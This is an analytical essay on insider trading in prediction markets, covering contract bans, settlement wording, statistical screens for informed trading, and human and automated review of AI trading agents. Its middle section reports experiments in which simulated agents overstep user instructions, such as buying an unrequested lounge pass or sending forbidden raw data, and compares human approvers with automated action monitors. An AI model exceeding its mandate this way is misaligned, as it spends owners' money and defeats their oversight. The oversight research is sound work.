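Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped develop the theory of prediction markets, thinks exchanges are wrong to keep insiders out. "You want them trading," he says in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg, 2026). He argues that a market exists to inform decisions and that its prices are most accurate when the people who know most take part.

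If someone who knows that an event will happen buys a contract from 20 cents up to 80, everyone else learns for free that the event is more likely than they thought. The Adam Smith Institute's *But, but, insider information is the very point of prediction markets* applies this to a ceasefire, arguing that if one is coming, oil prices will fall, and the public is better off when they fall sooner. *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007) had already warned that limits on insider trading might discourage companies from using such markets to gather information. Companies run internal markets to draw on their employees' private knowledge.

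Hanson accepts that organisations may use contracts to protect their secrets, and he does not dispute that a soldier's bet on a coming mission is a security risk. But he objects to a general duty on everyone to help keep secrets. Society lets journalists publish what officials tell them, so he argues that, to be consistent, a law that bars government employees from trading should also bar them from talking to reporters.

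The comparison with journalism is weaker than it sounds. A reporter who learns of a planned strike can delay the story, check it or leave out the date, but a market price reveals the information automatically when an insider trades on it, and the insider profits from the leak.

Insiders also have a reason to reveal as little as possible, since each rise in price makes their next purchase more expensive. One well-known case suggests they can succeed. A trader made about $485,000 on Polymarket by betting, at an average price of about 7.4 cents, that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela. Macey and Enriques report that the insider bets had no noticeable effect on the price. If that is right, the public got almost no information in return for the trader's profit.

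Prediction markets also don't seem to depend on insiders for most of their accuracy. Macey and Enriques cite research on Polymarket by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, which attributes most of the accuracy to about 3% of accounts. These traders rely on public information and are active in 78 markets on average, so they are probably good analysts rather than people with inside information about one event. Excluding insiders from a market on elections or inflation should therefore reduce the accuracy of its prices only slightly. The loss would be larger where public information is scarce, but a leak would often do the most harm in those markets.

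A more practical objection is that bans may push trading offshore. The CFTC counts this risk as a reason against banning a contract. If Kalshi removes a contract and the same people move to an anonymous venue, the authorities know less than before.

But some traders will not move offshore. An insider can win only what other people are willing to lose, so a ban that keeps casual traders away also reduces the insider's possible profit. Offshore traders can still face prosecution. US authorities charged the soldier accused of betting on the Maduro operation even though he had used an unregistered platform. The risk of displacement is a good argument for keeping contracts that an exchange can supervise adequately, but not for listing a contract on a secret military operation, which supervision cannot make safe.

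### Restrictions short of a ban

For contracts that are risky but worth keeping, the Collective recommends checking identities, holding the winnings from suspicious bets until the exchange has looked for conflicts of interest, and offering fewer contracts with narrow dates. Replacing a one-day contract with a one-month contract makes knowledge of the exact day much less profitable but still gives the public an estimate of how likely the event is.

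A limit on position size can help too, but the exchange should count contracts rather than dollars spent. A $1,000 bet can win $1,000 if contracts trade at 50 cents, but $19,000 if they trade at 5 cents. A limit of 1,000 contracts per person keeps the possible profit below $1,000 at any price. The limit works only if the exchange can link accounts that belong to the same person.

AI agents call for an extra precaution because an agent that searches the web or follows other traders can enter a risky market without its owner noticing. Each order may also be too small to require the owner's approval. By default, the agent's software could block any order in a high-risk category until the owner approves it, whatever the amount. The owner might then notice that the agent was relying on a leaked document or copying a suspicious wallet.

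### Writing and settling the contract

An exchange decides how to word a contract and how to settle it, and no later review of orders can correct either decision. Macey and Enriques mention that Kalshi ran into serious trouble settling a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader.

Careful drafting can replace one such problem with another. Suppose an exchange follows the CFTC's suggestion and lets a contract on a leader's departure pay out for natural death but not for assassination. If the leader dies and his government does not state the cause, the exchange has to decide whether someone killed him. Traders who know the answer, or who can influence the official statement, have an advantage that the original contract did not give them.

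An exchange could have two employees check every contract before listing it and again before paying out, with an AI model as a third opinion. The employees should work separately, because one who sees that the other has written "resolve yes" will tend to agree. Before listing, the model could also generate unusual outcomes and apply the contract's wording to each one. If the model and the two employees disagree about a case, ordinary traders probably will too, and the exchange should rewrite the terms.

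The AI model should be able to raise an objection but not outvote the employees. It may rely on the same false news report as they do. If many trading agents run on the same model, they may share its misreading of the terms, so their agreement with it would not show that its reading is correct. The employees should be strictly banned from trading because they learn the outcome of a disputed contract before anyone else.

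Exchanges could not give every contract a long review. Macey and Enriques cite a CFTC count of more than 8,000 contracts listed in May 2026 alone. Having two people spend 15 minutes each on every contract would take about 130 hours of work a day across the industry. Many contracts share a template, so reviewers could approve the template once and save their time for new or high-risk wording.

### Five contracts compared

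The ratings and treatments in this table are this reference's own judgement. A high score on one feature does not by itself determine how a market should be treated. For example, a small committee sets interest rates in secret, but outsiders can forecast its decision from public data and the result is clear within minutes. The strike contract has no comparable advantages, and checks on traders cannot remove a pitcher's control over his own throw.

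| Contract | Few people know or control the outcome | Official secrets | Market can affect the event | Thin trading | Unclear wording | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US strikes a named country by Friday | High | High | High | Medium | High | Do not list |
| The first pitch of a baseball game is a ball | High | Low | High | High | Low | Do not list |
| A delivery company's quarterly orders pass a stated number | High | Low | Low | High | Low | List with employer checks and a cap on contracts; agents need approval for every order |
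| A central bank cuts interest rates this month | High | High | Low | Low | Low | List, but bar the bank's staff; agents may trade within a mandate |
| A named candidate wins a national election | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | List under ordinary rules, but bar candidates and campaign staff; agents may trade within a mandate |

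## Do human reviewers catch bad trades?

Pre-trade approval is worth the delay only if the person approving can tell a bad order from a sound one. In one trading error, which two regulators reconstructed almost minute by minute, a professional approved a disastrous order twice. Recent experiments measure how often other people approve bad actions proposed by software.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

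On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge but entered an order to sell $444 billion. Its UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm almost £62 million in total.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader mistakenly typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, and so ordered 58 million units of a share index priced at about $7,700 each. Another field, which multiplied quantity by price, should have exposed the error, but the price feed was unavailable and the software used a price of −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. The trader checked only that field, although others on the screen showed the correct total.

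At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. One soft warning concerned the total value of the basket, but it gave no figure because price data was missing. The trader could override the soft warnings or cancel the whole basket, and overrode them without reading the full list. A final box then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

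| Who or what acted | Action | Value left to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Enters a basket of 349 orders | $444 billion |
| Hard limits | Block 58 orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares each | $196 billion |
| Trader | Overrides the soft warnings and confirms the total | $196 billion |
| Trading system | Rejects seven orders because of missing data and closed markets | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls | Suspend 242 orders after selling begins | $24.6 billion |
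| Trader | Cancels everything at 09:10:30 | $0, after sales of $1.4 billion |

Software stopped about $418 billion of Citigroup's $444 billion basket, though $7 billion of that was stopped only because some markets were closed for a bank holiday. The trader's two approvals did not stop any of it. The FCA said a hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but its London desk did not have one.

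The trader eventually found the error at 09:07, on a different screen. They expected the firm to hold about $1.1 billion more in shares than it owed, but the screen showed it $800 million short, and the gap was growing. Cancelling took several attempts and roughly three more minutes. By then a broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million. It would probably have lost far more if its algorithm had not been spreading the sales over the whole day. An AI agent's order for event contracts may fill instantly, before anyone can cancel it.

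Two monitoring teams also missed the error. One was covering for absent colleagues and did not act on 284 alerts about large orders while it answered clients' questions about why the market was falling. The PRA found that the other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

Like Knight Capital's, this case is strong evidence for hard limits on size. It is weaker evidence against pre-trade approval, because the trader was checking their own order and already believed it was for $58 million. Someone else might have questioned an order for $196 billion.

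### Experiments with people who approve an agent's actions

In three studies from 2026, an AI agent proposed actions and participants accepted or refused them, roughly as an agent's owner would. Some of the actions involved spending money, but none was a market trade.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action took about eight seconds per decision and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. About a third of these participants approved the lounge pass.

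The second experiment varied what the reviewer could see. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent attaches a file built from the raw invoices. The file name and recipient look fine, so the reviewer has to know where the file came from to catch the violation.

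Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, 43% when they saw its exact details, and 32.5% when they also saw the original instructions and a full log. A fourth screen arranged the same facts around one sentence stating what the action would do, and volunteers approved 24%. This last improvement may be chance, because the 95% interval for the change runs from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. Seeing the evidence at all helped much more, but it also slowed volunteers down. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the summary sentence.

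Human reviewers did worst in the largest experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In it, 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, and partway through each session, one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. A second AI system that automatically reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

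| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary sentence and evidence | 20 | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 39% | 60% |
| Anthropic, coding commands | 1,053 | One request per session | 14% |

The obvious difference is how often something was wrong. A volunteer who finds a problem in every second request keeps looking, whereas a tester who has approved 40 harmless commands expects the next to be harmless too. A shell command is also harder to read than "buy a lounge pass", so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But mistaken trades should be rare as well, and they will get rarer as agents improve, so the 14% may be a better guide than the 60% to how well people would review a busy trading agent.

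Approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them after seeing too many, explains only part of the 14%. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and that fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of commands caught only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. The testers mostly caught commands that the check had also caught.

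Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product, and fewer interruptions let customers run it for longer. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters. It reviewed research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Nine studies found the bias and four did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their real work, and many of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. An owner with $10,000 at risk should be more careful than a paid tester, though Citigroup's trader was an expert doing real work.

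Expert reviewers can also change a correct answer to match a machine's wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples against a 25% threshold, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they dropped a correct judgement after wrong advice, and in 29 the advice corrected their mistake. Time pressure did not make them drop correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

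People reviewing an AI system's suggestions also correct them less often when doing so takes extra effort, according to a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Citigroup's pop-up required this kind of effort, because a trader who did not override the warnings had to cancel the basket and start again. A trading app could instead let the owner reduce the order or send it back with a question.

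The experiment closest to finance had a more encouraging result. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers court decisions against people who have not answered a claim, often over a debt. Reviewers have to check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. An AI assistant that cited the relevant documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by 24% to 34%. Reviewers of trading agents do similar work when they check an agent's stated reason against a contract's resolution terms, and a link to the exact clause should help them too.

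### What people do after months of approving

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to run individual actions, according to Anthropic. Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, because most of the commands are harmless, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, since a plan gives users more to disagree with. Still, people evidently engage more with plans than with a stream of small requests.

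Many users then stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in.

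*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides less favourable evidence. It examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do. Because these are reports of trouble, they cannot show how often automatic approval goes well. Interruptions work as a safeguard only when a person notices the problem before the damage is done.

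Coding differs most from trading in how easily mistakes can be reversed and recognized. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public interface appeared irreversible. A filled order normally can't be undone. A programmer can also run a test and learn within minutes that the code is broken, while a trader may wait weeks for a contract to settle and still not know whether the bet was foolish or unlucky. An agent could therefore earn its owner's trust through a run of good luck.

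Trading orders should be easier to review than coding commands in one respect. An order has only a few standard fields, so an extra zero is simpler to spot than a destructive option in a long command. The habit of clicking through harmless requests probably carries over from coding to trading, though the exact percentages probably don't. Anthropic found a group of agents that traded cryptocurrency with little human direction, but it could not tell whether their trades were real.

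### A caseload of 200 orders

Suppose an agent proposes 200 orders a day and its owner spends 30 seconds reviewing each, or 100 minutes in total. If 1% of the orders are wrong and she catches 60% of those, she stops an average of 1.2 bad orders a day and lets 0.8 through.

Thirty seconds per order is realistic for a reviewer who reads the evidence, given the times Hossain and colleagues measured. The 60% catch rate is more doubtful, because it matches Yan's result in a test where 39% of the actions were bad. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the same 100 minutes of review would stop 0.27 bad orders a day, or about one every four days.

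Yan's participants also mistakenly refused about 6% of the actions the user needed. At that rate, the owner would reject about 12 of her 198 sound orders while stopping 1.2 bad ones.

She could instead have software rank the orders by risk and review only the top 20. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this approach by treating a reviewer's attention as limited. It argues, from an illustrative example rather than measurements, that a person will read the requests if a system sends five a day but rubber-stamp them if it sends five hundred.

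The number of bad orders she stops is

N × e × r × c,

where N is the number of orders, e the share that are wrong, r the share of the wrong orders that reach her and c the share of those she catches. Here N × e is 2. In the table, the 85% catch rate for a five-minute review is a guess.

| Review | Time per order | Total time | Bad orders that reach her (r) | Caught (c) | Bad orders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
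| All 200 | 30 seconds | 100 minutes | 100% | 60% | 1.20 |
| Top 20, good ranking | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 80% | 60% | 0.96 |
| Top 20, good ranking | 5 minutes | 100 minutes | 80% | 85% | 1.36 |
| Top 20, useless ranking | 5 minutes | 100 minutes | 10% | 85% | 0.17 |

With a good ranking, the reviewer can read only the top 20 orders and get four-fifths of the benefit of reviewing all 200 in a tenth of the time, or a slightly better result in the same time. She also refuses about one sound order a day instead of 12. If the ranking is no better than chance, she catches almost none of the bad orders, however carefully she reads. If she spends five minutes on each order, the ranking has to put at least 71% of the bad orders in the top 20 to match a review of all 200.

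It is hard to rank orders well for human review because the mistakes that need human judgement, such as a misread deadline, often come in orders of ordinary size in ordinary markets. Software can easily rank a $196 billion order first, but a hard limit would stop that order without human review. To rank the less obvious mistakes highly, the software has to compare the agent's stated reason with the contract's terms. Software that runs on the same AI model as the agent may misread those terms in the same way.

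Reviewing some low-ranked orders as well can catch bad trades that the ranking misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of US food-aid payments. When the AI system flagged 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target by reviewing only the flagged cases, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary review of the other cases. With perfect flagging, those numbers rose to 21 and 27, so the combined method depended less on how well the AI system flagged errors.

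However, random checks are a slow way to find out whether the ranking works. If the owner reviews ten of the 180 low-ranked orders each day, and those 180 contain 0.4 bad orders on average, her sample will include a bad one about once every 45 days. Inserting fake bad orders and seeing where the software ranks them would be much quicker.

### Which designs the evidence favours

Software should enforce limits on size, price and total exposure, because people get tired and approve absurd numbers. Automatically checking each action also looks promising. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, software that tracked where data came from cut the number of unsafe actions one agent carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while the number of tasks the agent completed properly fell only from 104 to 100. The researchers assumed the software had a complete and trustworthy record of the agent's actions. A check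 on trades would also need accurate contract terms.

Human review makes most sense for the agent's strategy, any change to its limits, and the small number of orders that the software cannot evaluate. The experiments also support showing the reviewer the sources and resolution terms with each request. A reviewer can reasonably check every order from an agent that places three a day, but the evidence for having a person approve every trade by a busy agent is much weaker.

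Letting owners set limits in advance does not guarantee that the limits will work. Yan had one group write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". This group blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Some of the gap may come from differences between the participants, because late recruits all joined this group. The test also had no caps on money or losses, but it suggests that a trading app should come with firm default limits instead of asking owners to write their own.

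A trial on a live market could settle much of the disagreement. A broker such as Webull, whose customers' agents can already trade event contracts, could recruit volunteers and give them the same agent, the same markets and small stakes in real money. It would randomly assign them to approve every order, to rely on preset limits and a stop control, or to use the limits and also review the riskiest orders.

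About once a week, the software would insert a faulty order with a missed deadline, an outdated source or an extra zero. Volunteers would know that tests could occur but not when, and the software would block the faulty orders before they reached the exchange. If the tests came much more often, people would start looking for them, which is also a weakness of experiments in which half the requests are bad.

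The broker would record how many faulty orders each group stopped and how much money the ones it let through would have lost. It would add the profit lost when volunteers refused sound orders or the price moved while an order waited. If each person were tested once, about 95 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 60% and 40% of faulty orders. Detecting a difference between 20% and 14% would take about 600 people in each group.

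The trial should last at least three months, because it needs to measure what reviewers do after the novelty wears off. If reviewers who must approve every order still stop most of the faulty ones in the twelfth week, and save more money than the delays cost, approval is worth requiring even for fairly active agents. If they stop only 10% or 15%, owners would do better to spend that time on the limits.

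## Can statistics tell an insider from a skilled or lucky trader?

Someone who wins an unlikely bet may have had inside information, done better research than other traders, or been lucky. The trading record looks the same in each case, so exchanges and researchers use statistics to narrow down the suspects. The oldest methods come from the stock market, but DeNault and Taylor argue that many of them work poorly for event contracts.

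Stock-market regulators mainly look for two patterns. One is a single huge bet shortly before news. FINRA's SONAR system and the SEC's ATLAS start from a sudden price move, such as a 40% jump after a drug trial, and search for people whose trading just beforehand was unusual for them. The other is a long run of wins, which might come from a law firm employee who repeatedly trades ahead of clients' mergers. The SEC uses its Artemis system to find these repeat insider traders.

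The stock-market method of searching for unusual trades just before the news can miss an insider such as the delivery-company employee, who knew the number that would decide her contract and could buy weeks ahead. Insiders who trade shares are less certain of a profit, and even hackers who stole company results before publication did not always make one. The method should still work for contracts on elections or interest rates, where insiders may learn the result only shortly before everyone else.

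A percentage threshold also means different things at different prices. A 40% rise could take a contract from 5 cents to 7, which changes the apparent probability by only 2 percentage points, or from 50 cents to 70, which changes it by 20. A contract at 80 cents can't rise by 40%.

Win rates are the most misleading statistic. DeNault and Taylor put the benchmark for an honest stock-trading strategy below 70%, so a stock trader who wins 95% of the time stands out. In prediction markets, traders commonly buy nearly certain contracts at about 98 cents and hold them until they pay $1, a strategy called "bonding". A trader who does this wins almost every time without inside information, and earns about 2% on each purchase.

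### Comparing wins with prices

A fairer test compares a trader's wins with the number that the prices implied. If p is the price paid for each contract, and each contract concerns a separate event, the score is

z = (wins − sum of p) ÷ √(sum of p × (1 − p)).

The sum of the prices is the expected number of wins if the market was right. The square root is the standard deviation, the usual gap that luck produces. A score near zero means the trader did about as well as the prices implied.

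| Trader | Wins | Wins expected | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 contracts at 95 cents | 96 | 95 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 20 contracts at 20 cents | 12 | 4 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

The trader with the 96% win rate did nothing remarkable, but the one who won 60% of her bets did much better than the prices implied. If the prices were right, she would win 12 or more of 20 bets by luck about once in 10,000 tries. (The usual conversion from z to a probability gives about one in 250,000, but it is unreliable for so few bets.) Even a result this rare doesn't prove insider trading, because if a million accounts each made 20 such bets, about 100 would do this well by luck.

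The score also assumes that the bets are independent. Suppose the 20 contracts covered only five events, with four contracts on each that all pay out together. In that case, the trader got three of five events right. Her score falls to 2.2, and luck would produce a result at least this good about 6% of the time. Spreading bets over several accounts doesn't add evidence either. *I rebuilt 0xinsider around Polymarket sports and esports* (Lasn, 2026) treats four wallets that back the same side of the same game as a single observation.

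Prices can also be wrong. On Kalshi, Bartlett and O'Hara found that "yes" contracts about a single person or company were overpriced at every level, from longshots to favourites. Someone who always bought "no" in those markets could beat the prices without knowing anything about the people or companies. Lasn, who runs a tool that tracks Polymarket wallets, found that large sports purchases were priced accurately, with buyers paying 60.6 cents on average and winning 60.7% of the time. For large purchases outside sport, the win rate differed from the price by 6 to 10 percentage points in most price ranges. A better test would therefore use the historical win rate of similar contracts at the same price instead of the price itself.

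Even with that correction, a high score can come from good execution. A bot that buys contracts on 10,000 separate events at 48 cents and wins half of them scores 4.0, close to the trader with 12 wins out of 20. Its average profit of 2 cents per contract comes from waiting for a good price and requires no information about the outcomes. This strategy is realistic, since a paper by Joshua Della Vedova, summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, found that more accurate traders were not more profitable, because they usually bought after the price had moved. Patient orders and early positions mattered more to profit than accuracy did.

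### Scoring each wallet in each market

Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, look for informed trading on Polymarket with a broader set of clues. Mitts and Ofir, who are law professors at Columbia and Haifa, covered more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. They score each wallet separately in each market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about the others she bets on. The score combines five signals:

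- **Size against others:** how large the bet is compared with other people's bets.
- **Size against habit:** how large it is compared with the trader's own history.
- **Profit:** how much the trade made.
- **Timing:** how shortly before the event the trader bought.
- **Direction:** how far the trader kept to one side of the market.

Combining signals makes sense because each one alone has an innocent explanation. Rich people make large bets, and anyone with a firm opinion buys one side. But the timing signal has the weakness DeNault and Taylor describe. The delivery-company employee who bought three weeks before the announcement would score high for direction and profit but low for timing.

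The study's best-known figure, 210,718 wallet-market pairs, is the number that Mitts and Ofir flagged. They call the pairs "suspicious" in their own summary, and Mitts refers to more than 210,000 suspicious bets in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, instead presents the figure as the number of pairs they screened.

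The flags average more than four per wallet, which is hard to reconcile with each one marking a rare event. The 50,000 wallets must already have been a selected group, since Polymarket had about 1.7 million accounts by the end of 2025, but the threshold for a flag also appears to have been low.

The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time. Mitts and Ofir report that this exceeds chance by more than 60 standard deviations in a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see what luck would produce. The figure is so high partly because the sample is large. If the 210,718 bets were independent, one standard deviation of the win rate would be about a tenth of a percentage point, so a gap of 6 or 7 points would be enough to reach 60. Many of the bets concern the same events, so the true uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests.

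The win rate is also problematic as evidence because profit is one of the screen's five signals, so the screen favours winners. A fair comparison would require shuffling the trades, applying the same screen to the shuffled data and measuring how often the flagged traders won. Mitts and Ofir mention the permutation test in their summary but don't describe its steps there.

The summary also does not show how they estimated $143 million in "anomalous profit". Mitts told Columbia Law School that "these traders earned $143 million in aggregate profit", which suggests that the figure is the total profit on the flagged pairs. If so, it averages only about $680 per pair and includes the profits of any lucky or skilled traders on the list.

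Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million "almost certainly a lower bound" because the screen covers only purchases, excludes positions under $500 and misses insiders who keep their bets small. These are good reasons to think it omits some informed trading. But the total also includes the profits of any innocent traders who were flagged, and nobody knows which error is larger, so it may not be a lower bound on insiders' profits.

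Mitts calls the analysis "just a statistical screen" that cannot show whether anyone obtained information improperly. He told Business Insider (2026) that he and Ofir generally wrote of "informed" rather than "insider" trading. Many of the informed trades concerned the 2024 presidential election, for which some traders had built forecasting models by state and county. Mitts counts the output of such a model as non-public information because the rest of the world did not have it. Building such a model is lawful and useful, so a high score can point to the kind of trader that prediction markets are meant to attract.

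Mitts and Ofir add that they can't see a trader's whole portfolio. A large bet on war may protect an investor whose other holdings would lose value if war broke out, and a winning trade may be one part of a strategy whose other parts lost money.

Ruling out luck does not show where a trader's information came from. NPR's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026) describes a trader who won five bets on pardons and made $316,346. Mitts put the odds of this by chance at "virtually zero". He said the trader could have been a White House insider, or could have had the information without being one.

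### Testing for skill by reversing trades

Gómez-Cram and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck by comparing each account's actual trades with randomized versions of them. Nechepurenko explains the method in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. The researchers keep the events, markets, sizes, prices and times of an account's trades but randomly reverse their direction, so that some purchases become sales. They reverse all the trades on one event together, because those trades usually depend on the same outcome. They repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the random directions would have earned at least as much as the trader did.

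If a trader buys one "yes" contract at 20 cents and wins, she gains 80 cents. Reversing the trade turns that gain into an 80-cent loss. For the two traders in the table, assuming one contract per event, the test leads to the same conclusion as the price-adjusted score. Randomly chosen trade directions match the profit of the trader with 96 wins about 31% of the time and the profit of the trader with 12 wins about 0.2% of the time.

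The researchers applied the test to Polymarket's trading history from 2023 to 2025 and called an account skilled if trading in random directions matched its profit less than 5% of the time. About 3.1% of accounts, or 54,477, passed. Another 29% made money but didn't pass, and these "lucky winners" took about 69% of all gains. A regulator would therefore learn little about who has skill from a list of Polymarket's biggest winners.

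A 5% threshold lets through about one unskilled account in 20, so some of the 54,477 must have been lucky. To check, the researchers randomly divided events into two groups and tested accounts on each. Of the accounts that passed in one group, 44% also passed in the other, compared with the roughly 5% expected if every pass were due to luck. This implies that roughly two-fifths or more of the accounts that passed the first time must have had some lasting advantage. In comparable tests of mutual-fund managers, only about 10% of those rated "skilled" keep that rating.

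This is the best evidence that many successful traders are more than lucky, but it doesn't show where their advantage comes from. Nechepurenko notes that the test cannot distinguish someone who finds mispriced basketball contracts from someone who trades on classified information. Jia (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, also found that profitable Polymarket wallets behave very differently from one another. A surveillance team could at least run the test separately for sport, politics and military markets, so that consistent success in basketball would not make an account look skilled at predicting air strikes.

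The test cannot detect an insider who trades on a single event. With one event, there are only two possible directions, so a random choice matches a winning trade half the time, however large or unlikely the win. Even four wins out of four would be matched by random choices about 6% of the time. The researchers required at least ten events per account, which makes the test more reliable but excludes the soldier or employee who opens an account to trade on one secret.

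### Measuring how much the price moved before the news

The Information Leakage Score starts from the market instead of the trader. Nechepurenko developed it to measure how much of a contract's total price movement took place before the public learned of the event:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final payout − opening price).

If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the news and pays $1, its score is (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.5, which means half of the price movement came before the news.

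A high score may mean that insiders traded, but good forecasting also produces high scores. One of the researchers behind the skill test reports in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that prediction markets correctly predicted 78% of company earnings results a day ahead, compared with 62% for analysts. The markets' greater accuracy may have come from leaks, better research by traders, or both.

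The score requires an exact time for the news and is sensitive to which time is chosen. For a contract on a US strike on Iran by 30 April 2026, the score was 0.113 when Nechepurenko took the time of the event from news articles and −0.331 when he used the time of settlement instead. The same prices could therefore suggest either a small leak or a market that had moved the wrong way.

Contracts with a deadline, which make up most of the documented insider cases, create another difficulty. Suppose a contract on whether a law will pass by 30 June opens at 60 cents and sinks to 30 cents as weeks pass without a vote. An insider then learns that the vote is coming and pushes the price up to 40 cents before the law passes. The score is (0.40 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = −0.5, which hides the leak. Replacing the opening price in the numerator with the 30 cents that the passage of time alone would have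 produced gives (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.25, a better measure of the insider's effect. But this correction requires estimating what the price would have been without the insider, which nobody observed.

The method rarely worked in Nechepurenko's (2026) large-scale test, *Information Leakage at Population Scale*. He began with 12,708 markets on military action, regulation and company news, where insiders seemed most likely, but only 88 yielded a score. The rest dropped out for reasons such as an event that never happened, contract wording too vague to date the event, or gaps in the price record. Only 12 of the 88 scores stayed reasonably stable when he varied the time of the event slightly. When he repeated the dating for a sample of markets, the two attempts agreed on the exact day only 57.8% of the time, against his target of 90%.

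The method also failed to produce a usable score for 31 of the 32 markets that Nechepurenko listed from eight publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading. The exception, a market on the approval of a bitcoin fund, scored 0.012, which means that almost none of the price movement came before the news. Fourteen of the 32 failed because they used terms such as "strike" or "custody", which make it hard to name the moment when the event took place. The Information Leakage Score may help an investigator study a clearly worded contract, but it is not ready to screen an exchange.

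### The wallets that bet on the Iran strike

In the hours before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, six new Polymarket wallets bought contracts on a US strike by that date, some for as little as 10 cents. They made about $1.2 million in total, according to Mitts and Ofir. The user "Magamyman" placed a first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and made about $553,000. (Nechepurenko's *Per-Market* paper dates these trades to October 2024 and describes an Iranian strike on Israel, but Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, gives the February 2026 date.)

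The win is weak evidence of inside information, because a lucky guess at 17 cents pays off about one time in six. Six wallets that bet on the same strike give only one observation. The skill test would exclude a wallet that traded only this event, and Nechepurenko could not score the Iran markets in the large-scale study because their wording was too ambiguous. Mitts and Ofir's screen fits the case much better, since it uses size, timing and direction. But they present the Iran wallets as a leading example of the problem, so flagging those wallets would not show how well the screen works on new cases.

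The wallets are suspicious because of their behaviour. Block Scholes' *Did Polymarket traders call the US airstrikes on Iran in advance?* (2026) examined 8,142 trades by the 42 highest earners in three markets on the strike. One new account, "Careless-Bug", put about $60,000 into contracts with several different deadlines, made $468,000 and quickly moved the money out of Polymarket. Two other accounts opened on the day of the attack and made nearly $100,000 each.

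Most of the 42 accounts did not fit this pattern. The median account had been active for about 39 days before it first bet on the strike and had traded in 98 markets, and some had traded in thousands. Block Scholes judged that a few high-scoring accounts looked more like well-informed or well-connected traders, because they bet on many Iran contracts and left some of their money on Polymarket afterwards.

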